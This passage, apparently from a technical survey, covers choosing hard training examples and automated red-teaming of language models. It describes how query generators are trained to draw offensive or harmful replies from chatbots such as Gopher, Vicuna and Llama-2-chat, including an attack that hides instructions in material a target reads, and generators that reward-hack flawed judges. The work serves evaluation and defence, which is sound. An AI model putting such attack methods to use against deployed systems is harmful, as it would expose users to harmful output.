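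On the corrupted CIFAR-100 data, this method reached 60% accuracy, compared with 4% for selecting by plain loss. On Clothing-1M, a million web images with unreliable labels, it exceeded 69% accuracy after two passes through the data, while random selection needed 30 passes. The held-out model in that experiment was 62% accurate and had trained on a tenth of the data. *Prioritizing Samples in Reinforcement Learning with Reducible Loss* (2022) adapts the idea to choose which past experiences a reinforcement-learning agent should train on again.

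Calculating reducible loss requires a reference answer for every candidate, so developers cannot use it to choose which items to label. Selecting by reducible loss also tends to miss rare kinds of query. Mindermann and colleagues built a dataset in which 20 of 100 categories supplied 80% of the images. Selecting by plain loss yielded more images from the rare categories than random selection did, and selecting by reducible loss yielded somewhat fewer. Choosing fewer rare items is sensible for raising average accuracy but bad for finding unusual failures. Queries of kind C, which make up 1% of ordinary use in the earlier example, would hardly appear in the held-out data. If the current model gave the right answer to one of them a probability of 10% and the held-out model gave it 12%, the query's reducible loss would be 0.18, which is lower than the loss for the item with the wrong answer.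 Developers can counter this by putting more of the queries they care about into the held-out set.

### Filtering out easy items with AFLite

Developers can also approach the problem from the other end by deleting the easy items. AFLite, short for lightweight adversarial filtering, removes items that a simple classifier can get right, often from superficial cues such as a word that usually goes with one answer. *WinoGrande* (2019), a dataset of common-sense problems, introduced the algorithm, and Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, gave it a theoretical basis and tested it more widely. It works as follows:

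1. Fine-tune a language model on a small part of the dataset, then discard that part. *WinoGrande* used 6,000 of its 53,000 items.
2. Use this model to convert every remaining item into a list of numbers that represents its content.
3. Split the items at random into two parts. Train a simple classifier on one part and record its predictions for the other. Do this with m different splits.
4. Calculate each item's predictability score, the share of its recorded predictions that were correct. If E(i) is the collection of predictions for item i and yᵢ is its label, the score is

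$$\tilde p(i) = \frac{|\{\hat y \in E(i) : \hat y = y_i\}|}{|E(i)|}.$$

5. Remove the k items with the highest scores, but keep any whose score is below a threshold τ.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until a round removes fewer than k items or the dataset has shrunk to the chosen size.

Le Bras and colleagues applied AFLite to SNLI, a large natural language inference dataset, and cut its training data from 550,000 items to 92,000. The accuracy of RoBERTa, a leading language model at the time, fell from 92.6% to 62.6%. Training on a random 92,000 items lowered it only to 88.3%, so the smaller dataset was not the main reason for the drop. Repeating the filter also mattered, since removing the most predictable items in one pass with one model left RoBERTa at 72.1%.

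Human accuracy also fell, from 88.1% to 77.8%, which suggests that AFLite keeps a larger share of disputed items. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) confirmed this by filtering test sets with 18 different models. On the two datasets with individual human labels, filtering with stronger models left items on which the labellers agreed less. The study could not determine how many of these items were hard, ambiguous or mislabelled. The filtering also made model rankings unstable.

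### Difficulty-based selection for current language models

Recent methods for training language models to reason often select problems of medium difficulty. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts at each problem and learns from the differences between their rewards. If each attempt scores 0 or 1 and the model fails a fraction d of the time, the variance of the reward is d(1 − d). This is highest when d is one half and zero when all attempts succeed or all fail. *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that this variance approximates how much the model can learn from a problem. Training that dropped problems with very high or very low pass rates beat ordinary training while using less than half as many updates.

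*DARE* (2026) keeps a wider range of problems by sampling each one with a weight proportional to

$$\big[\hat d\,(1-\hat d)\big]^{\kappa/2},$$

where d̂ is the estimated failure rate and κ controls how strongly the method favours the middle. With κ = 2, a problem that the model fails 90% of the time appears 36% as often as one it fails half the time. In the running example, a query of kind C that fails 60% of the time would have a weight of 0.24, and a flawed query of kind D that always fails would have a weight of zero, even though it has the highest plain loss.

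Problems that a model never solves are common. *SPEED-RL* (2025) ran two small models 50 times on each of 1,000 problems from a mathematics training set. One model never solved 34% of the problems, and the other never solved 25.8%. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, found that none of the specialised training methods they tried worked on a graph-search task if the model never succeeded at the start. When they added easier problems to the training set, the model eventually solved the hard ones.

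*Hard Examples Are All You Need* (Pikus, Tiwari and Ye, 2025) reports gains of up to 47% from training on the hardest tenth of problems and only 3–15% from training on easy ones. This still fits the variance formula, because the hardest problems kept producing a mixture of successes and failures throughout training, while the easy ones soon produced only successes.

Aiming for medium difficulty still leaves some flawed items. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* examined 20 flawed coding tasks that the model sometimes solved and found that 153 of 515 rejected attempts passed once the faulty checks were removed. Such errors can harm training. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found that accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong reference answers rose. When half the answers were wrong, every improved training algorithm it tested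 still did 3.1–7.3% worse than the standard algorithm did with clean data.

Outside reinforcement learning, the usual measure of difficulty is perplexity, which rises with a model's average loss per token. The evidence on how to use it is mixed. *AutoData* (2026) compares its method with a filter that keeps documents in the middle of the perplexity range. But *An Empirical Study on Influence-Based Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) found that code samples in the middle were often the least useful, and that the differences were so small and varied so much by task that perplexity was a poor guide. *PPL-Factory* (2026) reports better fine-tuning results from a perplexity-based method that accounts for the task and the amount of data allowed.

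Any of these methods should beat random selection to be worth using. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) tested active selection for training on human preferences, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse responses, and found little or no benefit. It covered only one selection strategy and models of up to 7 billion parameters, so larger models may behave differently.

### When a pool is enough

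An existing pool is enough when it contains plenty of queries that cause the failures a developer wants to study and the scoring method can find them. Logged conversations, for example, are a good source of common mistakes. A pool can also help with measurement if developers correct for how they selected from it, although the benefit is uncertain. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) used a smaller model's predicted losses to choose 100 test items for a 70-billion-parameter model. Compared with random selection, this reduced the estimation error by about a quarter in one setting and increased it by 14% in another.

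A pool is not enough if it contains no examples of the failure developers are looking for, which is likely for rare kinds of query. A much larger pool may contain a few, but running the target on all of it takes a lot of compute, and a smaller predictor trained on familiar failures may give unfamiliar ones low scores. Logs from before a product gained a new feature contain no queries about that feature. In these cases developers have to create the queries, and a trained model can find failures that are not already on record. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024) argue this in *Adaptive Teachers for Amortized Samplers* for a "Teacher" model that learns where another model's loss is high.

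## Training the generator

Where an existing pool falls short, developers can train a generator by trial and error.

### The training loop

1. Choose a base model and give it a prompt describing the kind of query to write.
2. Sample a batch of queries from it.
3. Run each query through the target.
4. Score each response with the chosen error signal.
5. Update the generator's parameters to make high-scoring queries more probable and low-scoring ones less probable.
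6. Repeat from step 2 with the updated generator until the average score stops rising or the queries become too repetitive.

The target's parameters stay the same throughout. Developers need only its responses, so they can train a generator against a model whose internal workings they cannot see.

The generator can invent queries or rewrite existing ones. In *Exploring Weaknesses in Function Call Models via Reinforcement Learning*, Guo, Bo and colleagues (2026) trained a generator to rewrite requests for a target model that turns users' requests into calls to software tools. Each original request comes with a reference answer, and using varied originals helps to keep the rewrites varied. The generator earns 1 point if the target gets the rewritten request wrong and a larger model confirms that the request still makes sense and still requires the original tool. Otherwise it loses 1 point.

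Developers can carry out step 5 in several ways. The simplest is to fine-tune the generator to imitate the queries that caused errors. Reinforcement learning also uses the queries that didn't cause errors. In a common form, the training program compares each query's reward with the average for a group written from the same prompt. If one query in a group of five earns 1 and the others earn 0, the average is 0.2, so the successful query gets a score of +0.8 and the others get −0.2. The program then raises the probability of the successful query and lowers the probability of the others.

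When failures are rare, most groups contain no success to learn from. If 3.7% of queries succeed, about 17% of groups of five contain a success. At a success rate of 0.47%, only 2.3% do, and for a failure that occurs once in 100,000 queries, about one group in 20,000 does. Reinforcement learning therefore can't start from very rare failures unless a better prompt or earlier training makes them more common, or the error signal gives partial credit for near misses.

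### Four generators against one chatbot

Perez and colleagues compared four ways to generate queries that would draw offensive replies from a chatbot. The chatbot was DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model Gopher with a prompt telling it how to behave, and the generator was the same model with a different prompt. A smaller version of Gopher, fine-tuned on conversations labelled by people, estimated the probability r that each reply was offensive.

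In zero-shot generation, which uses no examples, the prompt began a list of questions to ask someone and did not mention offensive replies. The researchers sampled 500,000 different questions, and 18,444 of them (3.7%) drew replies that the classifier labeled offensive.

Few-shot generation added five of these questions to the generator's prompt as examples and left its parameters unchanged. The program chose the questions with probability proportional to exp(r/T), with T set to 0.1, so a question with r = 1 was about 22,000 times as likely to appear as one with r = 0.

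For supervised learning, the researchers fine-tuned the generator on the zero-shot questions that had drawn offensive replies. They made only one pass through the data to preserve variety.

Reinforcement learning started from the supervised model and used −log(1 − r) as the reward, so questions that came close to succeeding also received some reward. Output without a question mark received a reward of −3. The researchers also penalised the generator for drifting from the supervised model. They weighted this penalty by α and the reward by 1 − α, and tried three values of α.

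The table compares the results with questions that paid human testers wrote for an earlier project. Self-BLEU measures how closely each question's wording matches that of the most similar question in a sample of 1,000, so a higher number means less variety.

| Source of questions | Offensive replies | Self-BLEU | Questions that were themselves offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 3.7% | 42.3 | 2.3% |
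| Few-shot | 7.7% | 44.3 | 7.1% |
| Supervised | 8.7% | 49.8 | 9.0% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.4 | 13.9% | 51.8 | 13.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.35 | 27.7% | 79.3 | 19.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.3 | 42.3% | 84.4 | 18.9% |
| Human testers | 11.7% | 48.5 | 35.6% |

Few-shot prompting doubled the failure rate with little loss of variety, and supervised learning added only one more percentage point. Reinforcement learning had a much larger effect, but it depended heavily on the penalty α. Lowering α from 0.4 to 0.3 tripled the failure rate, but 78% of the questions then contained the word "invisible". The generator had learned to ask what the chatbot would do if it were invisible, which often drew an offensive reply. This is a real weakness in the chatbot, but thousands of variations on the question reveal little more about it than the first few.

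Some of the extra failures came from ruder questions, which say less about how the chatbot treats polite users. But this doesn't explain the whole increase. Among questions that were not themselves offensive, about 10% of those from the α = 0.4 generator drew an offensive reply, compared with 3% for zero-shot and 5% for the human testers. (The paper attributes the figures behind the 10% to α = 0.3, but they only add up for α = 0.4.)

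With few-shot prompts that strongly favoured successful examples and no further training, a 7-billion-parameter version of Gopher drew offensive replies 13.4% of the time, almost matching the much larger model after reinforcement learning at α = 0.4. Its questions were also more varied, with a lower Self-BLEU of 33.7, although 36% of them were offensive. Developers should therefore try good few-shot prompts before using reinforcement learning.

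### The penalty for drifting from the base model

The drift penalty stops the generator from putting everything into the single query with the highest reward. Write g₀(x) for the probability that the base model writes query x, g(x) for the probability after training, and r(x) for the reward. Training then maximises

$$E_g[r] - b\sum_x g(x)\log\frac{g(x)}{g_0(x)}.$$

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far g has moved from g₀. It is zero when they are identical and grows as the generator favours queries that the base model would rarely write. The number b sets the cost of moving. The best possible generator is

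$$g^*(x) = \frac{g_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/b}}{Z},$$

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, solve this equation for r(x) and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes

$$b\log Z - b\sum_x g(x)\log\frac{g(x)}{g^*(x)}.$$

The remaining sum is the divergence of g from g*. It can't be negative, and it is zero only when g equals g*.

Training therefore multiplies each query's original probability by exp(r/b), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Every extra b of reward makes a query about 2.7 times as likely. Perez and colleagues used a rule of the same form to choose their few-shot examples, with T in place of b.

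The example with query kinds A, B and C shows how sensitive the outcome is to b. Suppose the base model writes them in the same proportions as ordinary use (90%, 9% and 1%), and the reward for each kind is its error rate (2%, 10% and 60%). At b = 0.1, the weights are

$$0.90\,e^{0.2} = 1.10,\qquad 0.09\,e^{1} = 0.24,\qquad 0.01\,e^{6} = 4.03.$$

Kind C accounts for 4.03 of the total of 5.38, or 75% of the output.

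Now suppose 0.1% of the base model's queries are of a flawed kind, D, which always earns the full reward of 1, and the shares of A, B and C shrink slightly to compensate. The last two columns show the result.

| b | Share of C without D | True error rate without D | Share of C with D | Share of D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8% | 3.8% | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| 0.2 | 15% | 12% | 13% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 75% | 46% | 15% | 80% |
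| 0.05 | 99.9% | 60% | 0.3% | 99.7% |

At b = 0.1, D makes up 80% of the output, even though the base model wrote only one such query in a thousand. The measured failure rate rises from 46% to 89%, so training appears to have gone better, but the share of genuinely hard queries falls from 75% to 15%. Adjusting b can't solve the problem, because the share of C peaks at about 23%, near b = 0.13.

A validity check helps only if there is no kind of invalid query that it consistently accepts. Suppose a check rejects nine in ten of the D queries but always accepts the remaining tenth. Only one in 10,000 of the base model's queries falls in that tenth, but at b = 0.1 such queries would make up 29% of the trained generator's output.

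The problem gets worse as the target improves. If the target's error rate on C falls from 60% to 30%, the reward for C halves while the reward for D stays at 1, and the share of D at b = 0.1 rises from 80% to 93%. Guo and colleagues report something similar despite their validity check. They tried targets of several sizes, and a larger share of the rewritten requests were poor ones that exploited the reward when the target was the strongest, an 8-billion-parameter model. They don't say how large the share was, but they give it as one explanation for why training that model on the rewritten requests brought no clear benefit.

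### Learning from pairs of queries

Preference training replaces the numerical reward with pairs of queries, one that made the target fail and one that did not. Li, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Forewarned is Forearmed*, used it in a method called ReverseGen. They first fine-tune the generator on a small set of example queries so that it learns the task. It then writes a large batch, and a filter removes near-duplicates and, where needed, invalid queries. The target answers the rest, and the program sorts them into failures x⁺ and successes x⁻ and pairs them at random. For each pair, training minimises

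$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{g(x^+)}{g_0(x^+)} - \beta\log\frac{g(x^-)}{g_0(x^-)}\right),$$

where σ is the function that converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the generator makes the failing query more likely, relative to the base model, than the other one.

The formula comes from the optimum in the previous section, which implies r(x) = b log(g*(x)/g₀(x)) + b log Z. The unknown Z cancels when we subtract one query's reward from another's, so training can use the probabilities directly. The constant β corresponds to b.

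Li and colleagues repeat the process for three rounds, each time using the latest generator as the new g₀. This weakens the penalty, because it measures only how far the generator has drifted since the previous round. Under the ideal formula, two rounds at b = 0.1 have the same effect as one round at b = 0.05. In the example, this raises the share of C from 75% to 99.9%.

The method was tested on requests meant to draw harmful responses from Vicuna and Llama-2-chat, two 7-billion-parameter models from 2023. An automatic classifier judged the results.

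| Target | Generator | Example queries only | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 3 billion parameters | 6.7% | 19.8% | 32.8% | 56.7% |
| Vicuna | 7 billion parameters | 5.4% | 22.6% | 76.8% | 87.8% |
| Llama-2-chat | 3 billion parameters | 0.5% | 0.7% | 2.4% | 10.4% |
| Llama-2-chat | 7 billion parameters | 0.5% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 8.5% |

A generator less than half the size of its target could learn to write queries that succeeded against it more than half the time. Progress against Llama-2-chat was slow at first, as one would expect when only one query in 200 succeeds. By the third round, the larger generator's queries against Llama-2-chat had also become much less original, and their score on the paper's measure of novelty relative to the training queries, where higher is better, had fallen from 35.4 to 2.4.

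The method had a smaller effect on tasks other than safety. When Li and colleagues looked for multiple-choice questions on which Vicuna was unsure, one round of preference training raised the share of such questions from 14.3% to 23.8%. They then trained Vicuna on 10,000 generated questions to better match its confidence to its accuracy. On a scale where 1 is perfect, Vicuna scored 0.763 with questions from the preference-trained generator and 0.729 with questions from the generator trained only on examples.

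For school mathematics, preference training barely changed how useful the questions were as training data. A Llama 3 model trained on questions from the preference-trained generator scored 80.9% on a standard test and 59.3% on a harder variant, compared with 81.4% and 59.0% when the questions came from the generator trained only on examples. Even in the safety task, queries from the example-only generators gave most of the benefit. Training on them cut Vicuna's harmful response rate, averaged over three test sets, from 10.9% to 2.2%. Training on queries from the preference-trained generators cut it to between 0.7% and 0.8%.

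### A generator that takes the goal as an input

A generator trained to find one type of failure is of little use when developers start to worry about another. Padmakumar and colleagues at NVIDIA trained a generator that takes a plain-language description of its goal, so developers can change the goal without retraining the generator.

For each goal, a large language model writes specific examples of the unwanted behaviour, ways of disguising the request, and five yes-or-no questions to guide the judge. The generator, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, receives the goal with one example and one disguise and writes a query. The generator's reward is 1 if the judge finds the behaviour in the target's response, 0 if not, and −0.2 if the output is so badly formatted that the program can't extract a query.

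During training, the researchers tried using either another copy of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model or the target itself as the judge. The target usually worked better. In their best run, the target was Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, so the advantage may come partly from using a larger judge.

Most of the training goals involved offensive content. On new inputs for the training goals, the average success rate rose from 34% before training to 85% afterwards, as scored by a much larger judge model. The researchers held back several goals, mostly related to code, such as getting the target to use software packages that don't exist. On these, the same generator improved only from 21% to 29%. A version trained against Qwen instead of Gemma reached 38%, but if it were chosen for that reason, the held-back goals would no longer be a fair test.

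The two sets of results aren't directly comparable, because pattern-matching programs scored the unseen goals and missed some successes, including code in languages they did not cover. On some goals the score was zero both before and after training, because the automatically written inputs no longer matched what the program checked for. Still, the much smaller gain suggests that a good deal of what the generator learned was specific to its training goals. Results from longer training support this explanation, since success on the training goals was highest after three passes through the data but peaked earlier on some unseen goals. The researchers ran each setting only once, so small differences between them may be due to chance.

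The earlier single-goal versions were more prone to reward hacking and sometimes learned to copy an example from their own prompt. Padmakumar and colleagues attribute the improvement to the final version's detailed inputs and varied judging questions.

### Searching without training a generator

Two studies of machine translation use very different methods to search for each hard query separately. Both use models that rate a translation by comparing it with the original text, so neither needs a correct translation for reference.

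Zouhar, Xu and colleagues (2025) based MT-breaker, the method in *Generating Difficult-to-Translate Texts*, on how experts work. They asked seven translation specialists to look for weaknesses in a system and talk through what they were doing. All seven at some point took text from the internet and edited it. After finding a small error, most kept changing the same text to provoke a larger one.

MT-breaker automates this. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro receives a text and the target's translation of it, then revises the text to make it harder, and the target translates the new version. After ten revisions, the program keeps the version with the worst-rated translation. The search can start from an existing text or from one that Gemini invents. The researchers compared both kinds of search with a simpler method, which asks Gemini for ten difficult texts and keeps the hardest. The table shows the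 average of their two automatic quality ratings, on which 100 is a perfect translation. A language model rated how natural the texts were.

| Source of texts | Translation quality | Naturalness | Distinct topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing texts | 88.5 | 93 | 247 |
| Hardest of ten from a prompt | 73.4 | 54 | 131 |
| MT-breaker, from an existing text | 72.2 | 83 | 262 |
| MT-breaker, from an invented text | 51.6 | 30 | 148 |

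Revising existing texts made them about as hard to translate as the hardest of ten invented texts, while keeping them much more natural and varied. Revising invented texts instead made the translations far worse, but the revised texts were often too contrived to resemble anything a user would write. Search involves much the same trade-off between difficulty and naturalness as a trained generator.

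Telling Gemini the quality ratings during the search didn't help. With invented texts, it made the search less effective, and the average translation quality was 62.7 instead of 51.6. The researchers think Gemini kept returning to whichever text had the worst rating so far, even when further changes didn't lower the rating.

Professional translators' versions of the hardest of these texts scored little better than the machine's, and annotators called some of the invented texts untranslatable. In the Quizbowl study, by contrast, people could easily answer the questions that computers got wrong. MT-breaker may therefore be finding texts that are hard for anyone. It also finds some weaknesses of particular systems, since the texts were usually hardest for the system they targeted, so Zouhar and colleagues warn against using texts written for one system to compare it with others.

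A year later, *Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty* (Kalikman, Sukup and colleagues, 2026) presented ATO, a method that searches using a small model that predicts how hard a text is to translate from the text alone, without running the target. Because ATO has access to the small model's internals, it can calculate how replacing each word would change the predicted difficulty. It keeps 50 versions of the text at a time, tries about 3,200 replacements and selects the most promising. Grammatical text also gets a higher score. A more thorough version of ATO then makes a second series of replacements to turn the result back into fluent English. In one case, a sentence about the Iraq Study Group presenting its report became "That odd old man insulted Marta at the market today."

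On a scale where 1 is a perfect translation, ATO lowered average quality from 0.93 to 0.82 across three translation systems and five languages. Asking a language model to replace two words lowered it to 0.86, and so did the simpler version of ATO. Human raters saw a smaller drop in translation quality, from 3.8 to 3.4 out of 5, with overlapping margins of error. They also rated the new texts much less grammatical than the originals (2.4 against 4.0) and less plausible (2.8 against 4.4).

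The automatic measure of fluency had not changed, because the second series of replacements had optimised it. Search can therefore exploit a flawed measure just as training can.

### What each method costs and when training pays

These methods mainly use calls to the target and computing time. The table lists how many calls each method needs before it can produce its first finished query, and how many it needs for each query after that, including one call to test the query.

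| Method | Calls beforehand | Calls per query | Other main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompting | 0 | 1 | One response from the generator |
| Few-shot prompting, as in the Gopher experiment | 500,000 | 1 | Scoring the earlier responses |
| General-purpose generator | Up to 543,300 | 1 | About 720 GPU-hours, including judging |
| MT-breaker | 0 | 11 | Ten revisions by a large model |
| ATO | 0 | 1 | About 17 GPU-minutes |

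The figure for the general-purpose generator comes from 36,220 inputs, with five queries per input and three passes through the data. A smaller initial sample could also supply examples for few-shot prompting, so the figure for that method is not a minimum.

Suppose a fraction p of queries succeed before training and a fraction q afterwards. Finding one failure takes an average of 1/p calls without training and 1/q with it. If training uses N calls, it saves calls overall only when developers need more than

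$$\frac{N}{1/p - 1/q}$$

failures. For the general-purpose generator, p is 34% and q is 85% on the goals it trained on, so training saves fewer than two calls per failure. It breaks even only after about 306,000 failures. If the same number of calls had produced the improvement that Li and colleagues saw with the smaller generator against Llama-2-chat, from 0.47% to 10.4%, training would break even after about 2,700. It therefore pays best when failures are uncommon, but not so rare that the generator has no successes to learn from.

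Developers can get more out of training a generator by keeping the failures found during training, as Guo and colleagues do, and by reusing the generator for new goals or new versions of the target, as long as it still works on them. For a small test set, search is usually the better choice because it requires no training up front. ATO is especially useful when calls to the target are expensive and a good predictor of difficulty exists, while MT-breaker is more useful for finding weaknesses in one particular system.

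The break-even formula counts every failure equally, even when the generator keeps asking about the same topic, such as being invisible. If developers count only distinct kinds of failure, a generator with a high success rate may find fewer than the untrained model it started from.

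## Finding many kinds of failure instead of one

Collapse is a generator's tendency to repeat one successful kind of query, as the Gopher generator did with its questions about being invisible. Developers want high coverage, meaning that the generator reaches a large share of the target's distinct kinds of failure. One of OpenAI's aims for its attacker in *GPT-Red* (2026) is to produce attacks that are diverse as well as valid.

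### Why training for reward leads to collapse

If the reward depends only on whether each query makes the target fail, the thousandth version of a known failure gets the same reward as the first example of a new one. Suppose the target fails on 90% of one kind of query and 80% of another. With no other constraint, the generator gets the highest average reward by writing only the first kind.

The drift penalty is only a partial fix. By the earlier formula, if the base model writes both kinds equally often, the trained generator writes the first kind exp(0.1/b) times as often as the second. That is 2.7 times as often at b = 0.1 and 148 times at b = 0.02.

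Even when both kinds receive equal reward, luck can have the same effect. A generator usually learns only from queries it has just written. If the first batches happen to contain more successes of one kind, each update makes that kind more common in the next batch. Once the other kind has dropped out of the batches, nothing in the training data teaches the generator to produce it again.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) report an extreme case in *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*. They used ordinary reinforcement learning to train a generator against Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma, and it ended up writing almost identical prompts. These succeeded 98% of the time against Gemma and 91% against one other model, but never against the remaining nine models tested.

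### A bonus for novelty

Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, reward the generator for writing queries unlike its earlier ones. Training maximises

$$E_g\Big[r(x) - b\log\frac{g(x)}{g_0(x)} - \lambda_E\log g(x) + \lambda_1 B_1(x) + \lambda_2 B_2(x)\Big].$$

The first two terms are the usual reward and drift penalty. The third is an entropy bonus, which rewards randomness by paying more for queries the generator is unlikely to write. B₁ and B₂ measure novelty against X, the set of all queries written so far in training:

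$$B_1(x) = -\sum_n \text{SelfBLEU}_X(x,n), \qquad B_2(x) = -\sum_{x'\in X}\cos\big(\phi(x),\phi(x')\big).$$

B₁ penalises shared runs of n words, and B₂ penalises similar meaning, measured with an embedding φ (a list of numbers that represents what a sentence means). Each time the generator repeats a query, the bonus for writing it again falls, so training favours different queries.

The entropy bonus alone did not reduce the overlap in wording, because a generator can choose at random among a few old queries. Sampling more randomly or strengthening the drift penalty also worked less well than the full method. The generator trained with novelty rewards wrote more varied queries than one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, and it also succeeded more often against two instruction-following models. Hong and colleagues suggest that better exploration helped it find effective queries.

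They also found 196 queries that led the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model to give replies a classifier labelled toxic. But the four replies they print are mostly absurd. One is that college football is not a real activity, which the classifier rated 51% likely to be toxic. A novelty bonus can lead a generator to find more varied false alarms by the classifier, as well as more varied failures by the target model.

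When Lee and colleagues later tried the same method against this Llama model and Gemma, using a different classifier, the generator wrote very varied queries but none succeeded. The weights λ must be large enough to prevent collapse but not so large that the generator ignores failures, and Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the right values may depend on the model and task. According to *DiveR-CT* (2024), bonuses based on past queries also lose their effect as training continues. This is probably because one more repetition hardly changes a query's average similarity to tens of thousands of earlier ones.

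When Padmakumar and colleagues added a penalty for similarity to a set of reference attacks, their generator became slightly less successful on its training goals but more successful on new ones. With some settings, though, the penalty made training collapse, and they could not explain why.

### Choosing the goals first

Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI separate choosing what to test from finding a query that works. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, a language model first produces thousands of goals, either from a few examples or from an existing collection of attacks written by people. Each goal comes with its own yes-or-no question, which a judge uses to decide whether a query achieved it. Reinforcement learning then trains a generator to write queries that achieve the goals it is given.

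The generator can still use the same trick for every goal, so it writes a series of queries for each one and sees its earlier attempts. From the second query on, it earns a diversity reward based on the most similar earlier attempt:

$$R_{\text{div}}(x_t) = 1 - \max_{s<t}\,\cos\big(\phi_{\text{style}}(x_s),\,\phi_{\text{style}}(x_t)\big).$$

All the queries in a series share a goal, so φ_style leaves out the part of the embedding that represents goals. It is defined as φ_style(x) = φ(x) − Pφ(x), where P is the projection onto the space spanned by the embeddings of the goals' example attacks. What remains should mostly reflect style and tactics.

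The full reward is a product,

$$R = R_{\text{success}} \times R_{\text{example}} \times R_{\text{div}} \times R_{\text{length}},$$

so a generator cannot make up for a very low score on one term with high scores on the others. R_example rewards the first query for staying close to the goal's example attack. R_length favours short queries, because the generator had found that adding arbitrary text was an easy way to look diverse.

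The table gives results for unsafe requests to GPT-4 Turbo, averaged over ten attempts per goal. The variety scores are based on embeddings, and higher scores mean more variety.

| Method | Success rate | Overall variety | Variety of style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting with one example | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Novelty bonus | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
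| Goals first, no diversity reward | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Goals first, overall diversity reward | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Goals first, style diversity reward | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

Choosing goals first made the queries much more varied but somewhat less successful, and the generator often did not follow its goals. R_success averaged the scores from the goal's own test and a general moderation classifier, and the generator learned mainly to satisfy the classifier. By the goals' own tests, the version without a diversity reward succeeded 15% of the time and the other two only 3%. This problem did not arise in a second task, where the generator hid irrelevant instructions in material the target reads and the goal's test was the only measure of success. The success rate there rose from 2% with prompting to between 32% and 42%, with little loss of overall variety.

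### Keeping the best query of each type

Developers can also guarantee some variety by reserving a place for every type of query. Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, use an archive, a grid in which each cell stands for one combination of features, such as a category of harm and a style of request. If d(x) is the cell to which query x belongs and f(x) is how badly the target fails on it, the aim is to store in each cell z

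$$x_z = \underset{x:\,d(x)=z}{\arg\max}\; f(x).$$

A query therefore competes only with others in its own cell. The search repeats four steps:

1. Pick a stored query at random and choose a different cell to fill, favouring cells whose current queries work poorly.
2. Have a language model rewrite the query to fit the new cell.
3. Discard the result if its wording is too close to the original.
4. Run the target on the new query and have a judge compare the response with the one to the cell's current query. Keep whichever query drew the worse response.

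The method searches the grid without training a generator. Its advantage over searching each cell separately is that it can use a query that works in one cell as a starting point for another. In a version for trivia questions, the grid's features were topic, question word and length. The search filled 97% of the cells, compared with 90% when it wrote every question from scratch, and the questions were more varied.

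The number of filled cells can still overstate coverage. The program files each query under the cell the rewriting model was prompted to fill, without checking that the query belongs there. Before Samvelyan and colleagues added the similarity check in step 3, nearly identical prompts could occupy many cells. The check lowered the success rate against the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model from 99% to 92%, but it cut Self-BLEU from 0.79 to 0.42.

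The grid also limits the search to features someone has thought of. If the target makes mistakes with dates before 1900 and no feature concerns dates, the archive may hold one query that exposes this weakness by chance, or none. *RainbowPlus* (2025) allows several queries per cell, which raised the number of distinct prompts for one model from 100 to 10,418. This gives developers much more training data, but it does not add categories to the grid.

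### Sampling in proportion to reward

Variety can also come from changing what the generator aims for. A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, is a model trained to produce each item with probability proportional to its reward, so a query that earns half as much should appear half as often instead of disappearing. Lee and colleagues define the reward as

$$R(x) = \exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\,E_y\big[\log c(x,y)\big]\Big)\; g_0(x)^{1/\gamma},$$

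where c(x,y) is the classifier's probability that the target's response y to query x is harmful. The second factor favours natural text. β and γ control how strongly the generator favours success and naturalness.

With γ = 1, this is the same ideal distribution as under the drift penalty, with β as b and the average of log c as the reward. The difference is in the training, which minimises

$$\left(\log\frac{Z\,g(x)}{R(x)}\right)^2,$$

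where Z is a learned estimate of the total reward over all queries. The loss is zero for every query only when g(x) = R(x)/Z. If a query should appear once in 1,000 samples but the generator writes it once in 100,000, the loss is about 21. Training can calculate this loss for stored queries as well as new ones, so the generator can relearn a success it has almost stopped writing.

β and γ were hard to balance, especially against targets with safety training, so Lee and colleagues added a second stage. They collected every first-stage query that was successful and natural enough, then trained the original base model to imitate all of them equally. The second stage took about two hours, compared with nearly 42 for the first.

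They trained generators against the small Gemma model and tried the generated queries on ten other models. The last column shows the average success rate across those ten.

| Method | Success against Gemma | Average success against ten others |
|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompting | 18.3% | 16.7% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 98.5% | 9.1% |
| Novelty bonus | 0% | 0% |
| GFlowNet, first stage only | 11.6% | 13.6% |
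| GFlowNet, both stages | 85.2% | 49.7% |

The second stage accounts for most of the improvement, since the first stage alone did worse than few-shot prompting. But the second stage needs a good collection of queries to imitate, and an attempt to collect them with the novelty bonus against Llama 2 produced none.

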